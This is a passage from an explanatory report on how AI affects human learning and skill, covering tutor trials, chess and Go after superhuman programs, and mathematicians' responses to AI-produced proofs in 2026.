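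The average practice score was 28% without AI, about 14 percentage points higher with GPT Base, and 36 points higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored about 5 points below the control group's average of 32%, a relative fall of 17%. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored almost the same as the control group. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain from GPT Tutor. The tutor avoided most of the harm, but there is no evidence that students learned more with it than with their textbooks.

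GPT Base gave wrong answers about half the time, so its mistakes might have misled students. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem to a similar practice problem. Students did worse in practice on the problems that GPT Base tended to reason through incorrectly, but they did not do especially badly on the matching exam problems. Students most often messaged GPT Base to ask for the answer. The researchers conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying solutions without working through them.

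GPT Tutor was both given the correct solutions and instructed to withhold them, so the trial alone can't show that withholding answers made the difference. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the assistant also had the correct solutions but gave them out freely, and people still did worse afterwards. Together, the two studies make it likely that easy access to answers was a larger problem than wrong answers.

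### Later trials of tutors and guidance

Results since then have been mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identified six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI more thoughtfully. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests than learners who used the AI as they liked. The gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile of a class to about the 58th. The largest gain came from a structured sequence of prompts that Hou and colleagues gave to engineering students, but that trial had only 95 participants.

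In the other two experiments, the safeguard made no difference to test scores. At the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues gave programming students either a tutor called Iris, ordinary ChatGPT, or no AI for a 90-minute exercise. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more. Franco and colleagues, at the University of Nottingham, gave some students written advice on how to learn Esperanto with ChatGPT. The advice reduced the number who pasted in questions, but it didn't raise exam scores.

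In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor was better than an ordinary chatbot but no better than no AI at all, so *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating its result as a gain in learning. A more recent result looks similar. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 randomly chosen students in a university course on mathematical proof got an AI support system earlier than 78 others. The first group handed in better homework while only they had access, but the two groups did about equally well on the next exam, which they took without AI.

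The clearest gains come from AI tutors that teachers designed or supervised closely. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* cites a university physics trial in which students learned more in the short term from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active-learning classes. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76.4% of them with almost no changes. Students who got this help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. The result is weak evidence of what an AI tutor would achieve without supervision, and the tutor's designers helped run the trial.

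Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning either. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to read up on an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write about it. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test they took immediately afterwards without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was only marginally significant. More of the students with ChatGPT access broke the rules during the first test, but nobody did during the second. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduced the immediate gain from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified them.

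Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials that compared AI with no AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The trials covered subjects from dentistry to English, and many of the tools had safeguards, so the average doesn't predict the effect of any one chatbot. But it rules out the simple claim that using AI makes people learn less.

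What the students could hand over to AI may partly explain why the Middlebury and Turkish results differ. The Turkish students had problems with a single answer, and copying it let them skip practising the skills the exam would test. At Middlebury, more than half of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain something, and all of them had a fixed amount of time to study. Those who mainly had ChatGPT write for them produced better work on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. In ordinary coursework, people can also use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as everyone else scored as well as students who didn't use it.

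### How these safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to make people attempt a task before they get help. An attempt shows the learner which step they can't do and gives the tutor something specific to respond to. GPT Tutor required the student's work first for this kind of help. Delaying access to a tutor had disappointing results in the one trial of a delay that Contractor and Reyes describe. Fischer and colleagues gave students in Berlin an economics text, and some also got a tutor based on GPT-4. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with the text alone. Those who had to read for ten minutes first scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they only had to read during the delay and did not have to produce an answer of their own.

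Hints work by leaving part of the reasoning to the learner, but it is difficult to decide how much. A hint that is too vague leaves the student stuck, while a series of detailed hints can add up to the answer. GPT Tutor gave as little information as possible at first and more if the student kept struggling, so a patient student could presumably have extracted most of a solution step by step. In practice, students sent it more messages than they sent GPT Base, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with their own attempts.

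A third approach makes people form their own judgement, for instance by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or explain why a solution is right. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI advice. This is evidence about automation bias, but it doesn't show that people later perform better without AI, which is what Greengrass hypothesises. The two programmers who generated code and then questioned the AI about it had in effect set themselves a similar exercise. They got the highest scores in the trial, but two people are too few to draw a conclusion from.

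Finally, a tool can withdraw its help gradually as the learner improves. A human tutor might solve the first problem with a student, give hints on the next few, and then only check the answers. None of these trials compared gradual withdrawal with any alternative. Liu and colleagues removed all help at once, so some of the drop they measured may reflect the sudden change. A trial that removed the assistant in stages could show how much of the drop was due to that change.

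GPT Tutor combined prompts for an attempt, hints, and required explanations. The Turkish trial cannot show which of these mattered, and a school that copied only one might not get the same result.

### Why people may switch the safeguards off

AI companies now offer similar features to the public. Anthropic mentions ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes of Claude Code, its programming tool. None of the trials above tested these products. People choose whether to turn these modes on and can return to an ordinary assistant when they want an answer.

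The trials give reason to expect that many people will rely on AI when they could do more of the work themselves. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with an assistant mainly asked it for answers, although the instructions also offered hints and the pay was the same either way. In early pilots for the programming trial, Shen and Tamkin found that about a quarter to a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. They moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure that people complied.

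The Turkish students could not switch to another chatbot. Their laptops opened directly to the assigned tool, the rules forbade other websites, and a teacher and a research staff member watched the room. The researchers also told GPT Tutor to ignore attempts to override its instructions. At home, a student who grew tired of its hints could have pasted the problem into ordinary ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows what hints can do when people have no easy alternative.

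People may also see no reason to keep a safeguard on. Students who had used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and students who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance. Students with GPT Base asked for answers even though their exam scores counted towards their final grades, which gave them a strong incentive to learn.

Knowing that they rely too much on AI may not be enough to stop people from doing so either. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises a 12-week chess training programme that Stefanos Poulidis and his co-authors ran for 216 members of chess clubs. The training software automatically alerted everyone at important moments in a game, and one group could also ask it for the best move whenever they liked. That group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the players who got only the automatic help, according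 to Knowledge at Wharton. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players who could ask for moves knew they were relying on the AI too much, but still used it more as time went on. Limiting when help is available may therefore be more effective than warning people about using it.

Contractor and Reyes explain the temptation to delegate with a model of a student who cares about both knowledge and the quality of their work. Before AI, even a student who cared only about the grade had to learn something to earn it. If AI can write the assignment, the student's own effort no longer improves it, so students who place little value on learning have the most reason to delegate. They are also the least likely to choose a study mode. Employees face similar pressure when an employer rewards speed. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers in their trial to work as fast as they could, and the ones who delegated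 everything were the fastest.

Liu and colleagues doubt that study modes or limits on use can solve the problem, and call such measures "band-aids". They want AI companies to train assistants to give weight to what users will be able to do later, as a good mentor would, so that the assistant sometimes withholds help by default. They did not test such an assistant. A company that built one might lose users to a competitor whose assistant always gave the answer.

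### What the trials cannot show

None of these trials shows a lasting loss. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task, and the Turkish students took their exams in the same session as the practice. A person who learns less in one hour can often catch up in the next. The longer studies had mixed results. The Middlebury students were still slightly ahead after a week, but Dolan (2026) reports an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who had studied with AI remembered less several weeks later. In 2025 Microsoft noted that researchers had no long-term data on how generative AI affects learning.

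*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study compares problems that students could easily hand to AI with problems they couldn't, and supervised with unsupervised work, but it has no random assignment. Its evidence is better than a simple comparison of students before and after ChatGPT, but weaker than a trial of the same length would provide.

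The trials also provide little evidence about deskilling among experts. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of deskilling, but their participants, who already knew some fractions, probably didn't lose the ability to multiply them in ten minutes. A temporary drop in effort is more plausible, as it was for the Polish endoscopists. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had at least seven years of experience, but the trial measured how well they learned an unfamiliar library, not whether they kept their existing skills. Contractor and Reyes mention one trial of experts doing their own job, in which Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts, though a single trial is weak evidence.

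Another limit is that the tools have changed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered one message at a time, while current AI agents can carry out a whole programming task. Shen and Tamkin didn't test an agent, but they expect agents to reduce learning further because people no longer even have to write questions.

Finally, all of these trials measured performance without AI. For someone who will always have AI, the practice scores may matter more, and in Turkey students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI. The usual reply is that people need the skill to check the AI's work. Only Shen and Tamkin tested anything close to that skill, through questions on debugging, but they didn't give participants an AI to supervise. A more direct trial would have people learn a task with or without AI, then give everyone an AI that occasionally makes serious mistakes. If those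 who had learned with AI caught fewer of the mistakes, they would be worse off even with AI available.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason to protect basic skills, which is that people need them in order to learn other skills. A pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator. This is a weaker reason to protect knowledge of a programming library's details, which an AI can look up.

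## Chess and Go after machines became stronger than people

Most of the trials measured people's unaided work within minutes or weeks of their using AI. Chess and Go provide a much longer record. Professionals in both games train with programs that none of them can beat, then compete without the programs' help. Every tournament game therefore tests unaided performance, and databases hold millions of moves from these games.

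IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Players could not buy that machine, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) shows that publicly available programs reached the level of the best humans between 2002 and 2006. The version of the program Stockfish used in the paper is about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, on the Elo scale of playing strength. By the usual formula, a player 700 points weaker would score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

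In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0 in May 2017. Leela, the first program of this kind available to the public, came out in February 2017.

People have not caught up with the machines since. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the current number one Go player, won a match against the open-source program KataGo two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, estimates that this head start is worth about 18 points. Casual games suggest that two stones are seldom enough for a person to win. Morse says that another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its games against professionals who have the same head start.

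### Professional Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, the Go program KataGo chose its best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The score for decision quality is 100% minus the difference between these two estimates. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97%.

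The study scored each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. A game that leaves known sequences at move 10 scores 50, and one that leaves them at move 20 scores 40.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.6 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, so novel moves became almost as good as other moves on average.

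Shin and colleagues found several signs that memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain why Go players improved. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games had entered a new sequence by move 21. Players also got better at replying when an opponent departed from the program's best move, which would have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised.

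A comparison of play before and after AlphaGo cannot rule out other causes, but a smaller study provides a control group. Bilalić and colleagues describe work by Shin's group on Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. The army players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. However, KataGo judged the moves, so if players learned to share its mistakes, that would count as improvement.

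Professionals also seem to play more complicated games than they used to. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. This interdependence peaked in professional games between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. But it began to rise around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot be the only cause.

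### Slower gains in chess

Chess players improved more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 years old and the top 20 over 65. The top players began to improve in the mid-1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. Programs based on neural networks, which arrived in the late 2010s, brought no clear gain. Play got worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic or shorter time limits.

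Bilalić and colleagues suggest that players had less to learn from the new programs in chess than in Go. Older chess programs were already far stronger than any human, and neural networks added fewer than 30 Elo points. Go professionals suddenly had much stronger programs to learn from. The best Go program before AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,000, compared with almost 4,000 for the best human and more than 5,000 for AlphaGo's successors.

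The chess study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of programs from that of the internet. Bilalić and colleagues cite some better evidence from the 1980s, a study in which West German players, who could get chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. The computers helped only people weaker than the machines.

### Narrower openings and unequal gains

Although Go players improved, many of them now open their games in the same way. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves in each corner of the board in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13% of play before Leela's release and as much as 37% afterwards. The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the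 bottom tenth.

This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because a game can combine familiar corner patterns in an order nobody has tried. Morse says professionals learned from AI to break off a pattern early and play elsewhere, which would produce such games.

Openings had also narrowed before AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The variety of these openings was lowest in 2012 and rose moderately after AlphaGo. Beheim links the earlier decline to the merging of many small communities of players into a few large ones. His result suggests that AI is only one source of uniformity. It doesn't refute the finding by Choi and colleagues, because two moves are too few to reveal the change in corner patterns.

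The evidence that players imitate engines is mixed. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey of the chess community in which 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Go professionals now train by reproducing AI moves, and that Shin Jinseo's moves match the AI's more than 37% of the time. That figure alone does not show imitation, because Shin and colleagues studied moves going back to 1950 and about 40% of them also matched an AI's choice.

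Amateurs may benefit less than professionals. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people on Lichess, a website where players can have an engine review their finished games. Reviewing lost games was associated with later improvement, and reviewing won games with decline. After the researchers adjusted for motivation, neither kind of review had any effect on average. Stronger players were more likely to review their losses and gained more from each review, so the skill gap widened. Players also used a narrower variety of openings after updates to the review feature. The adjustment is questionable because it assumes that becoming keener on chess doesn't lead players to discover the feature.

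### Engines for preparation but not for play

Chess and Go organisers let players use engines before and after a game, but not during it. Major chess tournaments ban phones from the playing area, and officials can scan players for hidden devices. Analysts also compare players' moves with an engine's. Suppose players of a certain strength would pick the engine's top move in 55% of a set of positions. Over 200 moves, they would average 110 matches, and luck would rarely take the total above 125, so officials would question a player with 140. This method is much less likely to catch a strong player who gets help with a single critical move, so tournaments need the physical checks too.

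Under the ban, players still need unaided skill because they can use an engine's advice only if they remember or understand it. The ban also means that titles and prize money depend on that skill. In the second game of his match with KataGo, Shin Jinseo chose a long and difficult corner pattern and, according to Morse, played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's own answers. Players still cannot prepare most of the game this way. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later stages, where they have to think for themselves.

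Nobody has tested the ban on consulting engines during games by comparing similar players who compete with and without it. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may usually consult engines, gives some idea of chess without the ban. At the top level nearly every game is a draw, because engines rarely make a mistake that an opponent can exploit.

Banning AI during competition does not ensure that people practise well beforehand. In the Turkish school and the chess clubs, people who could use AI whenever they wanted relied on it in practice and learned less. Professional players have stronger reasons to resist doing this, since they make their living from unaided play and soon lose games if their training isn't working.

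### Could research, medicine and art adopt the same rule?

The ban works in chess and Go partly because people will pay to watch people play, even when a free program plays better. In *8 years later* (2024), published by Google, Lee Sedol writes that Go became even more popular in Korea after his defeat. Google has an interest in that account, but Beheim also calls the new programs a boon to the game. People also go to concerts and plays to see people perform, and some readers care who wrote a novel. Patients, by contrast, want their illness found and treated, whether by a person or a machine. Most funders of research want results, although some mathematicians propose opportunities that do not depend on AI.

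Players also find out quickly how well they did. A game is over within hours and an engine can then grade every move, so a professional whose skill is slipping will soon know. Mathematicians can get similar feedback on a proof written for a computer to check, but doctors who miss a growth often can't get it, and no score settles whether a poem is good. The ban would also be harder to enforce in these fields, because officials can't watch a research group for three years the way they can watch two players for an afternoon.

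The main purpose of a game is the contest, so no outsider is worse off if a grandmaster misses the best move. But a hospital that bans detection software may put patients at risk, and a laboratory that refuses AI may delay a treatment. Art is closer to games, since a literary prize can exclude AI without stopping anyone from reading books written with it.

Uniformity would also do more harm in research than in Go. Spectators may get bored when every Go player opens the same way, but *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that a "monoculture" of methods and questions makes science more vulnerable to error.

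Medicine and research can still use the rule in training. A simulator session or an oral examination is meant to test the person, can give a quick result and puts no patient at risk. Trainees could prepare with any AI they liked. No audience will pay to watch established doctors and scientists being tested, so hospitals and universities would have to make something depend on the result, such as a licence or a promotion.

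### Lee Sedol's retirement

People can also lose their reason for using a skill they still have. Lee retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. According to the headline of a Yonhap interview from that year, listed in the *'AlphaGo' directory*, he retired because he could not beat AI players. In *Article* (2026), a computer chess forum thread, a user called towforce quotes Lee as telling *MIT Technology Review* that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

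Professional Go play was improving on average around the time Lee Sedol retired. He seems to have felt that players were no longer the source of their best ideas, though he didn't complain of losing his own ability. Measures of decision quality would not capture this loss of authorship.

One retirement doesn't show how common this reaction is. Carlsen had the opposite reaction. He called AlphaZero, a chess program from AlphaGo's makers, his "hero" and said in 2019 that its influence had made him a very different player. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* concludes that AI led professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess, to retire earlier. But they may have retired because they were losing more often, not because they had lost interest.

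### The objection that lost skills are usually replaced

A wider objection is that societies have always dropped skills without being worse off. Few adults now do long division in their heads, and hardly anyone would give up calculators to bring the skill back. Go players had refined their corner patterns over centuries, then abandoned the most popular ones within a few years. Choi and colleagues found that the new patterns were better because they left the two sides more evenly balanced, so an effort to preserve the old ones would have preserved inferior knowledge.

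Go players replaced one kind of knowledge with another that they still had to remember, whereas people handed arithmetic over to calculators. Handing over arithmetic did little harm because calculators almost never make mistakes, a rough estimate catches most typing errors, schools kept teaching the basics, and people had plenty of harder mathematics to turn to. AI is less reliable than a calculator, and its errors are harder to spot. It may also take over the harder work that people would have turned to next.

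The familiar examples are also a biased sample, since people tend to cite the skills that nobody missed. The US Navy, however, returned to celestial navigation after deciding it had given up too much. The objection also doesn't address the loss to someone who, like Lee, valued the activity itself.

The objection rules out a general duty to keep every skill alive, but mental arithmetic is a poor guide to the skills people need to check a machine. An engineer can test one calculator against another, but two AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Finding it could require a person who can still judge the question independently.

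## Mathematicians' declarations on AI and understanding

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the programs become, but mathematicians cannot do this with open problems, because a theorem needs proving only once. It calls the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to such problems. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems.

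Mathematicians responded during the year with two declarations. In both, the signatories fear that people will lose the understanding that used to come with a proof.

### What AI proved in 2026

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

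Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. A smooth formula predicts roughly how many primes lie below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the prediction is never wrong by more than a constant multiple of √*x* log *x*. The proof's 17 million lines of Lean probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge did not publish a paper explaining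 it.

A Lean proof can still mislead people if its formal statement differs from the theorem they have in mind, or if its code exploits a fault in the checking program. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities ruled out both problems. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted it. The communities certified the proof the day after its release.

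These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary. Someone who read ten pages every working day would need about 24 years to finish.

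### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out on 2 June 2026, before most of these results. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

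The working group names five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

| What mathematicians value | What threatens it |
|---|---|
| Proofs, which make a result certain and show why it is true | AI produces convincing arguments that are wrong, and reviewers struggle to keep up |
| Named authors who take credit and responsibility for results | AI models reuse published work without citing it, and companies have trained many of them on work whose authors never agreed to this |
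| Arguments that anyone can check without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Institutions may reward the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of researchers who lack access to it or refuse to use it |
| Shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and exaggerate the part AI played |
| Understanding and judgement, which mathematicians develop by choosing their own questions | Companies may steer research towards problems that suit AI, and the field may permanently lose some of its understanding |

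The group's recommendations to individual mathematicians include three rules for published work. The first is that each paper should have a section disclosing the AI systems, proof assistants, other software and computing resources its authors used, so that readers can tell which parts need a different kind of checking.

Under the second rule, only the human authors are responsible for a paper's correctness and the completeness of its citations, even if an AI wrote the argument. This gives them a reason to check the AI's work before publishing it.

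The third rule reserves authorship for people. Authors should also look for the human work that an AI drew on, and say so in the paper if they cannot trace it. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). In OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, he found his favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He also found two papers that rely on it. Sauer was "stunned" and called the solutions "deeply creative". He could recognise his own idea because the solutions used it openly. Attribution is much harder when a model has learned an idea from many papers and gives no source.

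The Riemann proof is an awkward case for all three rules. Alpöge disclosed that he had worked with Claude, and because of the Lean checks, no one had to take his word that the proof was correct. But the working group also suggests that mathematical societies might require a human description of the central arguments in an AI proof, and Alpöge did not supply one. The authorship rule bars listing Claude as an author but leaves open how much credit Alpöge deserves. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage first compared him to someone who finds a book in a library and takes it off the shelf, then conceded that this made him sound too passive. Kakaes reported that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

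Some of the declaration quickly became outdated. The working group described AI as it stood in May 2026 and told governments not to "believe the hype" about companies' mathematical claims. Six months later, a computer check settled the most famous claim within a day. The danger of plausible but wrong proofs now applies mainly to results without a Lean proof, which made up more than half of the October release. Even for the results with a Lean proof, Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The concern about understanding has become more pressing, because people can now be certain that a theorem is true with no idea why.

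### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a letter. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that the letter came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed it.

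The medallists' argument has four steps:

1. The main goal of research mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Mathematicians valued solutions to famous problems because finding one took new ideas, which other people then studied, simplified and taught.
3. AI can now solve such problems without anyone going through that process.
4. If companies go on mass-producing solutions as a benchmark for their models, they may therefore damage the understanding that the problems used to promote.

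The letter describes problem-solving as a "tool and proxy" for understanding. As a proxy, a solution shows that somebody has understood something, and if solutions no longer show this, mathematicians can look for a better sign. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, does this by proposing academic credit for good explanations. But if people also learn mathematics by working on unsolved problems, using problem-solving as a tool, a new way of awarding credit won't replace what they learned.

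Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, gives an example of the tool in use. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he recalls trying at about age 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The first cubes are 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64. The gaps between them are 1, 7, 19 and 37, the gaps between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next gaps are all 6. He discovered that repeating this procedure on *n*th powers always leads to the constant *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). He did not come close to proving the theorem, but when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

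### Thurston's essay on proof and progress

The medallists' first two steps have a well-known precedent in William Thurston's essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think clearly about mathematics. Proving theorems is one way to do this, and he thought his profession gave it too much credit.

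One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it using a computer, which checked far more cases than a person could by hand. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand why it was true.

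His example shows that even long before modern AI, a proof did not always provide understanding. But Appel and Haken understood their overall strategy and could explain why checking those cases was enough. With the Riemann proof, people may first have to find out what the strategy is.

### Gowers's objection to a single goal

Gowers agrees with much of the letter, including the claim that mathematics faces a crisis, but he does not accept that understanding is the only real goal. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and solve problems to get there. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics and worries that the letter tells many of his colleagues, and himself, that they have the wrong temperament.

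He therefore analyzes the crisis differently, separating individual understanding from the collective understanding of the profession. He suspects that most of the signatories are more concerned about collective understanding. His spectrum also suggests that AI will affect mathematicians unequally. Someone who mainly wants to understand can still learn from an AI's proof, and may learn more than before. A problem-solver who has spent ten years on a question loses the chance to answer it first, and a clear explanation is little compensation. This is closer to Lee Sedol's complaint about Go than to a loss of understanding.

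Gowers has experienced a loss of this kind. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models learned to prove theorems without the group's insights, so one of the main reasons for the work disappeared. He still considers the study of human proof valuable.

The letter can be defended against his objection if it describes the purpose of the profession, not the motives of each mathematician. A doctor may choose medicine because she enjoys difficult diagnoses, even though medicine exists to make people healthier. The profession's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the letter. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that universities judge mathematicians by their lists of publications. He agrees that understanding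 matters most, but finds it strange that mathematicians rewarded output for decades and now blame machines for producing it efficiently. If he is right, mathematicians created the problem before AI exposed it, and they could fix part of it without the companies' help.

### Nguyen's objection that standards have always changed

In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the medallists treat today's form of understanding as permanent. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, then on symbolic calculation, and later on computer-assisted proofs. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, although its proof covers thousands of pages and no single person can fully absorb it. Nguyen thinks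 AI proofs continue this progression.

The strength of this precedent depends on what counts as understanding. A reasonable minimum is that at least one person can explain why a result holds, answer questions about it and build on it. The classification is a borderline case. Perhaps nobody can explain all of it, but people wrote each part, and specialists could answer questions about the parts they knew. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, it may have contained long stretches that nobody had ever understood. Mathematicians could come to understand it as well as they understand the classification, but first enough of them would each have to study a part.

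Nguyen also notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not studied. This works well and saves a great deal of time. When something goes wrong today, they can usually find a colleague or a textbook that explains the theorem. If AI produces most new theorems and nobody studies them, this help will become harder to find. Lean can guarantee that each theorem is true, but it can't help a researcher choose which one to try on a new problem.

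His last comparison is with navigation, where finding a ship's longitude once took exceptional skill and GPS now does it for anyone. Few people regret this, but sailors wanted longitude to reach port. The comparison supports handing mathematics over to AI only to the extent that people want it for the answers. That may be all an engineer wants when checking whether an algorithm is reliable, but a mathematician studying a pattern in the primes wants to know why it holds.

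### Whether mass production does harm

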